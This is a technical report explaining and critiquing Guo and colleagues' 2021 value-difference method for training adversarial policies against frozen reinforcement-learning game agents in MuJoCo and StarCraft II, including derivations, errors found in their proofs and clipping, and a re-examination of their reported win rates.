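# Adversarial policies in two-player games that are not zero-sum: the attack of Guo, Wu, Huang and Xing (2021)

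## Attacking a game-playing agent through its opponent

An adversarial policy is a way of playing a game that an attacker has trained to make a particular game-playing program, the victim, fail. The victim has finished training and no longer changes. The attacker plays against it and searches for a way of playing that it handles badly, without changing its code or tampering with its inputs. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, introduced the attack against simulated robots that play football and sumo. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, argued that this way of training the opponent assumes that whatever one player gains the other loses, and that most games break this assumption. They trained the opponent towards a different goal and reported stronger attacks, especially in the strategy game StarCraft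 II.

### Learning a game from rewards

The victim and the adversary both learn by reinforcement learning. An agent observes the state of the game, picks an action, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its policy to increase its total reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, in practice a neural network that outputs probabilities over the possible actions. In a two-player Markov game, both players act at each step, and the state and the two actions together determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. If the two rewards add up to zero at every step, the game is zero-sum. In a general-sum game, the rewards need not add up to zero, so the players can gain or lose together.

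Training relies mainly on two quantities. The value function $V(s)$ gives the total reward a player can expect from state $s$ onwards, with later rewards discounted. Gleave and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average action in the same state. If a penalty taker's state has a value of 5 and shooting now leads to an expected 7, shooting has an advantage of 2, and training should make it more likely.

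How much more likely is the delicate part. The advantages are estimates from games played under the old policy, and they stop being reliable once the new policy strays far from it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm that Gleave and colleagues used and that Guo and colleagues built on, deals with this by clipping. Write $\rho$ for the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

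$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2 and the clip holds $\rho$ between 0.8 and 1.2. An action with a positive advantage that the old policy chose 10% of the time earns no further credit once its probability passes 12%. The agent then plays new games with the updated policy, estimates new advantages and repeats.

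The victims in the robot games learned by self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself or, as here, against older versions of its training partner. The agent spends its whole training facing opponents that try to beat it, but it meets only the styles of play that those opponents happen to develop. As a result, policies that do very well against ordinarily trained opponents can fail catastrophically against one trained specifically to beat them, as Czempin and Gleave (2022) describe in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*.

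### The attack of Gleave and colleagues

Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI built a set of two-player games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and released the agents they trained. Gleave and colleagues attacked those agents in four of the games. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid robot takes a penalty kick and another keeps goal. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In Sumo Humans and Sumo Ants, two robots face each other in a round arena, and a robot wins by staying up after the other has fallen. The robots are humanoids in the first game and four-legged "ants" in the second. Each agent's input includes the position of its opponent's joints, which is how an adversary can influence a victim without touching it.

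Freezing the victim's network simplifies the attack because the adversary can then treat the victim as part of the environment. This turns the two-player game into a one-player learning problem, for which any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can be used. Gleave and colleagues used PPO, starting from a randomly initialised network. They trained the adversary for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the 680 to 1,360 million used to train each victim.

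The adversary received a single reward at the end of each game, positive if it won and negative if it lost or drew. It got no reward during play for standing up, approaching the ball or making contact, though the victims had received rewards of this kind early in their own training. Gleave told the podcast host Filan that learning from such a sparse reward had seemed hopeless, but that a co-author, Michael Dennis, was stubborn enough to keep trying. This approach, PPO maximising only the adversary's own reward, is called the own-reward attack in this report. Guo and colleagues later used it as the baseline for their method.

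The attack worked well in two of the four games. In the slides of their talk, Gleave and colleagues compare how often the adversary and a regular opponent beat the median victim. In Kick and Defend, the adversary won 93% of games and the regular opponent 80%. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% and the regular opponent 47%. In Sumo Humans, the adversary won less often than the regular opponent, 63% compared with 71%, and its win rate varied widely across the three victims, at 88%, 62% and 45%. The 86% comes from the best of five training runs, so it is not directly comparable with the averages over runs in later papers.

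How the adversary won drew more attention than the numbers. The goalkeeper fell over and stayed on the ground with its limbs contorted, and the kicker failed to score, sometimes falling over as well. The blocker did much the same, and the runner collapsed without any contact. In sumo, where falling means losing, the adversary knelt in a stable position in the middle of the arena and waited for the victim to fall while trying to tackle it.

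Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversary in You Shall Not Pass won because the victim, the runner, could see it. They replaced the part of the runner's input that gives the opponent's position with a constant. With this change, the runner beat the adversary in 99% of games but did worse against a regular blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. The adversary had therefore been winning by finding body positions that made the runner's network produce bad actions, not by blocking well.

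Strangeness alone does not explain this in every game either. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, though they won 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend, where the kicker loses if it misses. The attack did poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues point out that an ant's joints supply only 15 of the numbers in the victim's input, compared with 24 for a humanoid's, so the adversary has less influence over that input. Gleave acknowledged to Filan that ants are also harder to knock over.

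In the same interview, Gleave said it was an open question whether such attacks would work on a program that could beat strong humans, and he expected programs that look several moves ahead to be much harder targets. In 2023, Wang and colleagues successfully attacked one such program, the superhuman Go program KataGo. According to the slides for *SUB PLAY*, a later work on adversarial policies, the attack won over 97% of games and used less than 14% of the compute needed to train KataGo.

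### When one side's gain is not the other's loss

In Go, one side's win is the other's loss, and this is nearly true of the robot games as Gleave and colleagues set them up. An adversary that maximises its own reward in these games also minimises its victim's. Guo and colleagues start from the observation that designers seldom make two-player games strictly zero-sum, and they name two common departures.

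A two-player game may not be zero-sum because a draw gives both sides the same reward, or because players receive intermediate rewards during play in addition to the reward for winning or losing. Designers add intermediate rewards because an agent learns slowly if it receives no reward until the end of a long game, and because these rewards can encourage natural movement or discourage breaking the rules. In the StarCraft II set-up of Guo and colleagues, a player gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, plus further rewards for enemies killed and resources collected. An adversary that gathers more minerals raises its own total without changing the victim's.

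Suppose an adversary must choose between two actions. Action A gives the adversary +3 and the victim +2, while action B gives the adversary +1 and the victim −4. An adversary trained on its own reward picks A. One trained on its reward minus the victim's picks B, because the difference is 5 for B and only 1 for A. In a zero-sum game, the victim's reward is always the negative of the adversary's, so the difference is exactly twice the adversary's reward and both criteria rank the actions the same way. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and claim no advantage for their method in zero-sum games.

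The final rewards they list for two of the MuJoCo games show the same effect:

| Game and outcome | Adversary | Victim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo, adversary wins | +1000 | −1000 | +2000 |
| Sumo, draw | −1000 | −1000 | 0 |
| Sumo, adversary loses | −1000 | +1000 | −2000 |
| You Shall Not Pass, blocker stops runner and stays standing | +1000 | −1000 | +2000 |
| You Shall Not Pass, blocker stops runner but falls | 0 | −1000 | +1000 |
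| You Shall Not Pass, runner gets through | −1000 | +1000 | −2000 |

In sumo, an adversary that maximizes only its own reward has no reason to prefer a draw to a defeat. If it instead maximizes the difference between its reward and the victim's, a draw falls halfway between a loss and a win, so it gains by denying the victim a win. Draws are also easier to get under the rules Guo and colleagues describe, because a robot that falls from the arena without having touched its opponent draws, whereas Gleave and colleagues counted such a fall as a loss. In You Shall Not Pass, stopping the runner while lying on the ground is worth half the distance from defeat to full victory on the adversary's own reward, and three quarters of it on the difference. Gleave and colleagues' adversary had learned to stop the runner this way, and they had rewarded it as a full win.

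There is some dispute about whether the earlier attack is fairly described as maximising the adversary's own reward. The supplement to the paper by Guo and colleagues reproduces a reviewer's objection that Gleave and colleagues meant to train policies that minimise the victim's reward, so the natural baseline for StarCraft II would be an adversary trained to do that. The formula in *Adversarial Policies* does maximise the adversary's own reward. But Gleave and colleagues treated their games as zero-sum, where maximising the adversary's reward is the same as minimising the victim's, so the formula is weak evidence of what they would have done in StarCraft II.

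### What the attacker has to know

Guo and colleagues imagine a company that releases a strong game-playing agent and an attacker who trains an opponent to beat it for fun or profit. The attacker can play against the agent as often as needed, but has no access to its observations, policy network or value function. All of this matches the earlier attack, but Guo and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the reward the victim receives at each step. The adversary needs this information to train on the difference between its own reward and the victim's.

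They consider this realistic because the reward depends on who won and on statistics such as enemies killed or resources collected, which they say are always available to each player. This argument is hard to dispute for who won but weaker for the statistics, because an attacker can know how many resources the victim has gathered without knowing how much weight the victim's developer gave them in training.

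If the rewards are hidden, Guo and colleagues propose training an adversary where they are visible and then using it against the real target. To test this, they matched their strongest adversary in each of the five games against a regular agent it had not trained on. Across the games, these adversaries won or drew between 89% and 98% of the time against the victims they had trained on, and between 60% and 92% against the new agents. Much of the attack therefore carries over, but the new agents played the same games under the same rules. Transfer would be harder for an attacker who had to guess the reward design.

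### A second attack from an overlapping team

Wu, Guo and Xing, three of the four people behind this method, published another attack with Hua Wei in the same summer, and the two are easy to confuse. The attack in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) does not use the victim's reward and is designed to push the victim's actions away from what it would normally do. It adds a term to the PPO objective that grows when a change in the adversary's behaviour greatly changes the victim's next action, and shrinks when that change greatly alters what the victim observes, so that a small disturbance has a large effect. To compute the term, the attacker trains one neural network to imitate the victim's policy and another to predict the victim's next observation. The attacker also estimates how strongly the victim's decision depends on the adversary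 at each moment, and gives the term more weight when that dependence is high. In You Shall Not Pass the method won about 60% of games against 50% for the own-reward attack, and in a simulated game of Pong about 100% against 90%. The varying weight seems to matter, since the MuJoCo result fell back to about 50% with a constant one.

That 50% for the own-reward attack is far below the 86% Gleave and colleagues reported in the same game. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of initial states. They also averaged over eight runs, whereas the 86% came from the best of five. The attack of Wu and colleagues requires seeing the victim's observations and actions, which the method of Guo and colleagues does not, but it does not require knowing the victim's reward.

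## The value-difference objective and its guarantee

Guo and colleagues train the adversary to maximise its own value minus the victim's. If $\pi$ is the adversary's policy, $V^\alpha$ the adversary's value function and $V^v$ the victim's, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; V^\alpha_\pi(s)-V^v_\pi(s).$$

Guo and colleagues saw two obstacles to optimising this objective. The attacker does not see what the victim sees, so it cannot train a network to predict the victim's value from the victim's observations. An update that improves one of the two values may also worsen the other, so the difference could go up and down at random during training. In their value-difference attack, they deal with the hidden observations by rewriting the game as a one-player problem, and with the fluctuations by adapting a bound from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the algorithm that PPO simplifies.

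### Turning two players into one

The own-reward attack already treated the frozen victim as part of the environment. Guo and colleagues state the idea as Proposition 1: if one player follows a fixed policy, the game's transitions depend only on the other player's policy. Their proof has a slip in it. It replaces the probability that the victim takes a given action with a constant, $c$. A fixed policy stays the same throughout training, but it still gives different actions different probabilities, and those probabilities vary from state to state. The correct step is to average over the victim's actions, as Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, do. With $a$ for the adversary's action and $b$ for the victim's,

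$$\bar P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi^v(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

Suppose a sumo adversary kneels, and the victim lunges 80% of the time and waits otherwise. If the victim falls in 90% of lunges and 10% of waits, it falls with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Weighting both actions equally would give 0.5. Rewards must also be weighted by the victim's action probabilities. Once both are weighted this way, the proposition's conclusion holds, because $\bar P$ stays fixed while the adversary learns. The victim's value therefore also varies only with the adversary's policy, and the attacker can estimate it from the adversary's observations and the victim's rewards.

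The one-player problem is well defined only if the state includes everything that the victim's next action depends on. In three of the four MuJoCo games (all but You Shall Not Pass), the victims that Gleave and colleagues attacked are LSTMs, networks that carry a memory from one step to the next. Two of these victims in identical positions may act differently because their memories differ, so the state must include that memory, which the adversary cannot observe. Guo and colleagues define the state as something both players see, so their theory does not cover this case. Hidden information need not stop the attack in practice. When Guo and colleagues tested a victim in Kick and Defend that picked one of two policies at random for each game, the adversary still won about 80% of the time.

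An attacker can fail if the victim changes after the attacker has finished training. Bui and colleagues give an example from rock-paper-scissors, where an adversary trained against a victim that always plays rock will learn to play paper, and will lose every game if the victim switches to scissors. They also prove a bound on how much the adversary's best achievable return can change when the victim's policy changes slightly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is so loose that it is informative only when the two victim policies are almost identical.

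### A floor for the adversary and a ceiling for the victim

Define the victim's advantage $A^v(s,a)$ as the effect of the adversary's action $a$ on the victim's expected total, compared with the adversary's average action in that state. If the victim expects 5 and kneeling by the adversary would lower this to 2, kneeling has a victim advantage of −3. Lemma 1 then gives the change in the victim's value when the adversary moves from policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$:

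$$V^v_{\pi'}(s_0)-V^v_{\pi}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^v_\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the average runs over games played with the new policy. Each advantage is, on average, the victim's reward at that step plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present one. Summed over a game, the value terms cancel in pairs. What remains is the victim's total reward under the new policy minus its old expectation at the start. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, use the same identity for a learner's own reward.

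The lemma is awkward to use directly, because the attacker does not know which states the new policy will visit until it has played. Guo and colleagues follow TRPO in using the states that the old policy visits instead. Write $d_\pi(s)$ for how often the old policy visits state $s$, with later visits discounted. The approximation is

$$L^v_\pi(\pi')=V^v_\pi(s_0)+\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,A^v_\pi(s,a),$$

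and $L^\alpha$ is the same expression with the adversary's value and advantage. It is accurate for small changes and gets worse as the policies move apart. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that distance: it is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. With $D$ for the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state, the two bounds are

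$$V^\alpha_{\pi'}\;\ge\; L^\alpha_\pi(\pi')-C_1D,\qquad V^v_{\pi'}\;\le\; L^v_\pi(\pi')+C_2D,$$

$$C_1=\frac{4\gamma\max|A^\alpha|}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad C_2=\frac{4\gamma\max|A^v|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The lower bound on the adversary's value is TRPO's result. The upper bound on the victim's value is Theorem 1 of Guo and colleagues, who give a long proof in their supplement. A shorter proof applies TRPO's bound to a player whose reward is the negative of the victim's. That player's value is the negative of the victim's value, so a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other.

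Subtracting the ceiling from the floor gives

$$V^\alpha_{\pi'}-V^v_{\pi'}\;\ge\;L^\alpha_\pi(\pi')-L^v_\pi(\pi')-(C_1+C_2)D.$$

If the adversary keeps its old policy, the right-hand side equals the current difference in values. Its maximum over policies is therefore at least as large as the current difference. The policy that attains this maximum produces a true new difference at least as large as the maximum, so no update can reduce the difference, which is the monotonic guarantee in the paper.

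Guo and colleagues print the penalty constant as $C_1-C_2$, but it should be $C_1+C_2$. Both bounds loosen as the policies move apart, so subtracting one bound from the other adds their penalties. In a footnote, they argue that their constant is positive because training raises the adversary's value above the victim's, but the constants depend on each player's largest single advantage, not on whose value is higher. In a zero-sum game, the two players' advantages are equal in size and opposite in sign, so $C_1=C_2$. The printed penalty would then vanish, and updates of any size would count as safe. If the victim's largest advantage were the bigger one, the penalty would be negative and would reward larger updates. The guarantee holds with $C_1+C_2$, and the error does not affect training because the practical algorithm drops the constant.

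### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers only the difference between the adversary's value and the victim's, not either value separately. An update that raises the adversary's value by 5 and the victim's by 3 satisfies it. Guo and colleagues say their method minimises the victim's expected reward, but they don't prove this. A larger difference also need not mean more wins, since gathering minerals in StarCraft II is enough to widen it.

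The algorithm also differs from the theorem. The theorem assumes exact advantages, while the attacker has only estimates. Its penalty is also very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 39,600, which is then multiplied by the largest advantage. Schulman and colleagues noted in 2015 that such a penalty would make the steps very small. TRPO therefore replaces it with a cap on the KL divergence, averaged over the states visited. The region within the cap is the "trust region" in TRPO's name. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) shows that an average cap still limits how much worse an update can make the policy, which is weaker than a guarantee that no update makes it worse.

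Guo and colleagues depart further from the theorem by replacing the cap with PPO's clipping. According to *Mirror Learning* (2022), PPO trains well on a wide variety of tasks but fails to constrain the size of its updates, measured by either KL divergence or probability ratios. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) agrees that clipping defines no formal trust region, but notes that mirror learning theory gives ordinary PPO a different kind of improvement guarantee. That theory treats the effect of clipping as a penalty, which must never be negative. The objective that Guo and colleagues print does not meet this condition because of how it clips the victim's term.

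### The training algorithm

For their final objective, Equation 12 in the paper, Guo and colleagues apply PPO's clipped formula to each player's advantage and subtract the victim's term from the adversary's:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(\rho A^\alpha,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho)A^\alpha)-\min(\rho A^v,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho)A^v)\big],$$

where $\rho$ is again the ratio of new to old probability and the clip works as in PPO. Algorithm 1 in their supplement repeats four steps:

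1. The current adversary plays against the frozen victim, and the attacker records the adversary's observations and actions and both players' rewards.
2. Two value networks, one for each player, predict future reward from the adversary's observation $o$. For player $i$, the advantage at step $t$ is $r^i_t+\gamma V^i(o_{t+1})-V^i(o_t)$.
3. The attacker updates the adversary's policy by maximising Equation 12.
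4. The attacker refits each value network by least squares, so that its prediction at each step approaches the reward received plus the discounted prediction for the next step.

Both networks take the adversary's observation as input, so the attacker never needs the victim's, but this makes predictions of the victim's reward less accurate. In the MuJoCo games, each robot observes the velocities and contact forces of its own joints but only the positions of its opponent's. In StarCraft II, the players start in different corners of a large map, and the adversary has to explore before it finds the victim's base. A network that predicts the victim's future reward from such a partial view will often be wrong, and with the one-step formula above, its errors go directly into the advantages. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses an estimate that can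 draw on the rewards of many steps, so it depends less on the value network.

Guo and colleagues kept the settings of the own-reward attack to make the comparison fair. They added one setting, the weight of the victim's term. They varied it between 1 and 4, found little change in the strength of the attack or in how well it transferred to other victims, and settled on equal weights. On a server with 32 CPUs, the value-difference attack took about 1.4 times as long as the own-reward attack on average. You Shall Not Pass took 20 hours instead of 16, and Kick and Defend 32 instead of 23.

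### Clipping the victim's term

Schulman and colleagues explain in the 2017 paper that, because of the minimum, PPO's objective ignores a large change in the ratio when the change would improve the objective, and counts it when the change would make the objective worse. A minus sign in front of the minimum reverses this, so the objective counts large changes that would improve it and ignores those that would make it worse.

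Take $\epsilon=0.2$ and an action of the adversary's with a victim advantage of +1. The action helps the victim, so training should make it rarer. PPO's cautious form of the term would be minus the maximum of $\rho A^v$ and $\mathrm{clip}(\rho)A^v$, which is what results from running PPO on the negative of the victim's reward. The two versions compare as follows:

| Ratio of new to old probability | Victim's term as printed (minus the minimum) | Cautious form (minus the maximum) |
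|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

Under the cautious form, halving the action's probability raises the objective no more than reducing it by a fifth. The printed term keeps increasing as the probability falls to zero, so it doesn't restrain the update. It also fails if training has accidentally made the action 1.5 times as likely, because it is flat at that point and provides no gradient to lower the probability again. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) stresses that the minimum in PPO matters for the optimisation itself, in addition to making the objective a lower bound.

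It is hard to say how much harm this does. When Schulman and colleagues removed clipping from PPO altogether, its average score over seven simulated robot tasks fell from 0.82 to −0.39, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. The value-difference objective is less vulnerable because the adversary's own term is clipped correctly. In a zero-sum game, where $A^v=-A^\alpha$, Equation 12 becomes $\rho A^\alpha+\mathrm{clip}(\rho)A^\alpha$, so only one of the two terms is clipped. The printed formula is therefore not equivalent to PPO in zero-sum games, although Guo and colleagues say it is. The underlying difference in values is still equivalent to the adversary's own value in those games. When Guo and colleagues tried a zero-sum version of StarCraft II, the two attacks reached similar win rates, so any harm was small in that case.

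The formula has the same form in the paper and in the supplement, but the code may compute something different. If the code followed the formula, the clipping error did the most harm to the comparison attack that only minimises the victim's reward, because the wrongly clipped term is that attack's whole objective.

### Subtracting the rewards first

Bui and colleagues, who built their own attack on the same objective, found a much simpler way to optimise it. Their Corollary 5.2 states that maximising the difference in values is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning with the adversary's reward minus the victim's as the reward. The reason is that a value is an expected sum of rewards, and both players' sums run over the same games:

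$$V^\alpha_\pi-V^v_\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r^\alpha_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r^v_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,(r^\alpha_t-r^v_t)\Big].$$

The attacker can therefore subtract the victim's reward from its own at every step and train with unmodified PPO on the difference. In the earlier choice between actions A and B, this difference would be 1 for A and 5 for B.

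This removes most of the difficulties that the longer derivation was meant to solve. One value network predicts the difference, again from the adversary's observation, and PPO clips the single advantage, $A^\alpha-A^v$, in the correct direction. TRPO's guarantee applies without a new theorem. Its penalty constant now depends on the largest value of $|A^\alpha-A^v|$, which is at most the sum of the two separate maxima. The attacker needs the same information as before, including the victim's rewards, but doesn't have to train a second value network.

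Guo and colleagues argued that straightforward extensions of existing algorithms could not guarantee steady improvement. The extensions they considered all treat the two players' values separately. One of them takes TRPO's bound for the adversary and subtracts a neural network's estimate of the victim's value. This version lacks the guarantee and did badly in their experiments. Its failure is evidence against that combination, but it does not show that the objective needs a new algorithm, because subtracting the victim's reward from the adversary's first gives the same objective and keeps the guarantee.

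None of this affects the change of goal, but any gain from that change comes from the reward rather than from the method used to optimise it. In practice, two separately trained value networks might still behave differently from a single one, since each makes its own errors. Guo and colleagues did not run plain PPO on the differenced reward, which would have tested this directly.

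## How much stronger the attack is

Guo and colleagues compared the value-difference attack with the own-reward attack in the four MuJoCo games and in StarCraft II, where players gather resources, build an army and try to defeat each other. The value-difference attack did better in all five games. The gap was widest in StarCraft II, where it won 98% of games and the own-reward attack won 31%. However, the own-reward attack also won 98% when it was rewarded only for the result of the game. Most of the gap in StarCraft II therefore seems to come from the other rewards used to train the own-reward attack, which an attacker is free to leave out.

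### The set-up and the choice of victims

In StarCraft II, both players control the Zerg, one of the game's factions, and choose from 165 macro actions, each combining several basic commands. Guo and colleagues used a small map designed for training learning agents, because an earlier team had needed about two days and more than 3,000 processors to train one agent on a full map. The bots that come with the game follow hand-written rules, which left no suitable victim, so Guo and colleagues trained two agents with PPO until each beat all seven bots in more than 94% of games. They used one as the victim and the other as the regular agent.

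Guo and colleagues trained each adversary six times from different random initial states, for 35 million time steps in the MuJoCo games and 1.05 million iterations in StarCraft II. Gleave and colleagues had tuned the shared MuJoCo settings for the own-reward attack, so these settings should not favour the new attack. The own-reward attack also trained for longer than in Gleave and colleagues' original experiments, which used 20 million steps.

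The choice of MuJoCo victims is less neutral. Guo and colleagues trained an adversary with the own-reward attack, played it against each of the released agents for 100 games, and chose the agent that beat it most often as the victim. That agent is a hard target specifically for the own-reward attack. If two attacks are equally strong on average but do badly against different victims, choosing the victim that one does worst against will make the other look better.

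The effect could be large in Sumo Humans, where the own-reward adversaries of Gleave and colleagues won from 45% to 88% of games, depending on the victim. It should be small in You Shall Not Pass, for which they list only one released runner. Guo and colleagues describe no such selection in StarCraft II.

### Win rates in the five games

Each win rate below is the highest value that the attack's average over six runs reached during training. Guo and colleagues calculated the paired difference by subtracting the own-reward attack's win rate from the new attack's in each run, then averaging the results. Neither attack won often in Sumo Ants, so the figures for that game are non-loss rates, which count draws as well as wins.

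| Game | Value-difference attack | Own-reward attack | Mean paired difference, in points (standard deviation) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 70% | 8.2 (2.8) | 0.002 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 73% | 51% | 24.1 (9.4) | 0.003 |
| Sumo Humans | 51% | 36% | 14.6 (9.0) | 0.007 |
| Sumo Ants (non-loss rate) | 88% | about 50% | 37.5 (6.2) | below 0.001 |
| StarCraft II | 98% | 31% | 56.9 (13.2) | 0.002 |

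For StarCraft II, the paired difference is 56.9 points, but the win rates of 98% and 31% differ by 67 points. Pairing the runs cannot explain the discrepancy, because the average of six differences equals the difference between the two averages. The two calculations must use win rates from different moments in training. The 98% and 31% are the peaks of the average curves, and Guo and colleagues do not say which moment they used for the paired test. If they used each run's best result, the baseline would average above 31%, because its six runs may peak at different times. The gap is very large on either measure.

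The p-values come from a paired t-test and give the probability of seeing a difference this large if the new attack were no better. All five are below the 0.01 threshold that Guo et al. set, and the printed means and standard deviations imply even smaller values for six runs. But all six runs in a game faced the same victim. The test therefore accounts for luck in training and in starting positions, but doesn't show whether the advantage would hold against other victims.

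Other experiments in the supplement also used the same unmodified victims, so they provide a rough check on the main comparison. In two of these experiments, the value-difference attack won 74% and 86% of games in Kick and Defend, and 37% and 47% in Sumo Humans. The own-reward attack won 55% in Kick and Defend, well below the 70% in the main comparison. In Kick and Defend, differences of this size are as large as the gap between the two attacks. They matter little in StarCraft II, where the value-difference attack won 98% each time.

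### The best adversary from each attack

An attacker needs only one good adversary and can train several to find it. The transfer test of Guo and colleagues allows this comparison, because it used the strongest of the six adversaries from each attack. These are the adversaries' non-loss rates against the victim each had trained on and, over 100 games, against the unfamiliar regular agent:

| Game | Value-difference, trained-on victim | Own-reward, trained-on victim | Value-difference, new agent | Own-reward, new agent |
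|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 91% | 83% | 70% | 60% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 89% | 84% | 60% | 64% |
| Sumo Humans | 94% | 93% | 82% | 74% |
| Sumo Ants | 89% | 61% | 88% | 45% |
| StarCraft II | 98% | 64% | 92% | 58% |

You Shall Not Pass has no draws, so its non-loss rate is the win rate. The best own-reward adversary won 84% of games, close to the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported for the best of their five runs. The new attack leads by 22 points on average but by only 5 when the best adversaries are compared, a difference that could easily be chance if these figures also come from 100 games. In this game, the new method may help mainly by producing a good adversary more reliably. Guo and colleagues also found that its results generally varied less from run to run. The best adversaries are nearly level in Sumo Humans too, but draws make up much of their non-loss rates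 and could hide a difference in wins.

The new attack transferred better to the unfamiliar agent in four of the five games. Its lead was largest in Sumo Ants and StarCraft II, the two games where it also had a large lead against the original victim.

An attacker may not need a strong agent to practise on. Guo and colleagues used fewer iterations of self-play to train a set of mediocre victims, which won on average only 18% of games against the well-trained ones. Adversaries trained against these weaker agents then beat the well-trained victims in 70% of games in Kick and Defend, 77% in You Shall Not Pass, 50% in Sumo Humans and 90% in StarCraft II. Those rates are close to those of adversaries trained directly against the well-trained victims. The experiment did not include the own-reward attack, so it doesn't show whether the new objective is responsible for these results.

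### Training only to hurt the victim

The referee who objected to the baseline thought that an adversary in StarCraft II should minimise the victim's reward and ignore its own. Guo and colleagues replied by training an adversary on only the half of their objective that concerns the victim's reward. In the MuJoCo games, this adversary won less often than the full method but was good at stopping the victim from winning. In the two sumo games, it stopped the victim about as well as the full method did, or better. In StarCraft II, it lost every game.

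Guo and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the map. By the time an adversary finds the victim, the victim usually has an army strong enough to beat an intruder, while an adversary with no reward for its own economy has not learned to build one. The referee also saw a drawback in training an adversary only to minimise the victim's reward, since a self-driving car trained this way would crash into its victim without regard for its own safety. Guo and colleagues agree, but concede that such a policy is more likely to be adversarial in the strict sense.

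Their reply shows that pure minimisation, as they implemented it, fails in StarCraft II, but it does not settle what the right baseline was. The clipping error may have weakened the attack, and the victim's reward included resources and kills. If rewards depended only on the game's result, minimising the victim's reward would be the same goal as maximising the adversary's. The control experiment below shows that an adversary can learn that goal in StarCraft II.

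To test the monotonic guarantee, Guo and colleagues used the variant that subtracts an estimate of the victim's value from TRPO's bound. It did much worse than the full method in all five games, and worse than the own-reward attack in every game except You Shall Not Pass. In StarCraft II it never won or drew. They conclude that the guarantee is especially important in complicated games. But the variant also lacks PPO's clipping, and their working algorithm loses the guarantee by using clipping. The experiment therefore compares two practical ways of optimising the difference, neither of which has the full guarantee.

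### StarCraft II without intermediate rewards

To check that the two attacks are equivalent in a zero-sum game, Guo and colleagues removed the rewards for resources and kills from StarCraft II, leaving only the reward for the result. They trained both attacks six times this way, and both reached a win rate of 98%.

They present this as confirmation of the theory, but it is also the most informative test of the headline result. The own-reward attack rose from 31% to 98% without using the victim's reward, once it was no longer rewarded for anything other than winning. An attacker could always have done this, since it doesn't have to train on the rewards that the game's developer chose. This version is also closer to the original attack, because Gleave and colleagues rewarded their adversaries only at the end of each game. The 31% comes from a version of their attack that adds intermediate rewards.

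An invented example shows how such rewards can mislead an adversary. Suppose a win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1. The adversary can play a long game, in which each side collects 3 points of intermediate reward and the adversary loses, or attack early, in which case each side collects 0.5 and the adversary wins. The adversary's total is 2 for the long game and 1.5 for the early attack, so the own-reward attack learns to play the long game and lose. The victim's totals are 4 and −0.5. Subtracting these from the adversary's totals gives −2 for the long game and 2 for the early attack, so the value-difference attack learns to win. An adversary rewarded only for the result would also learn to win.

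The value-difference attack's remaining advantage in StarCraft II is speed. It converged after about 0.8 million iterations with the intermediate rewards and about 1.6 million without them. The main comparison stopped at 1.05 million, so an adversary trained on results alone might not have finished learning. Even if the same number of iterations takes 1.4 times as long in StarCraft II, as it does on average, halving the iterations would save roughly 30% of the time.

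Two further experiments would show where this speed comes from. The first would train an attacker with plain PPO on the differenced reward, which would separate the effect of the reward from that of the new algorithm. The second would train an attacker on its own reward, starting with intermediate rewards and then phasing them out, much as Bansal and colleagues did when they trained the MuJoCo victims. This attacker might learn quickly and still end up playing to win, without knowing the victim's reward.

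Guo and colleagues did not repeat the control in MuJoCo, arguing that agents there cannot learn to stand or run without intermediate rewards. But Gleave and colleagues had trained adversaries on the final result alone in all four games, and in two of them the adversaries won without ever standing up. The control was therefore possible, and without it, it is unclear how much of the MuJoCo gap would remain. The gap in You Shall Not Pass is especially doubtful, because the baseline there earned less for stopping the runner from the ground, which had worked in the original attack.

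### A comparison by another team

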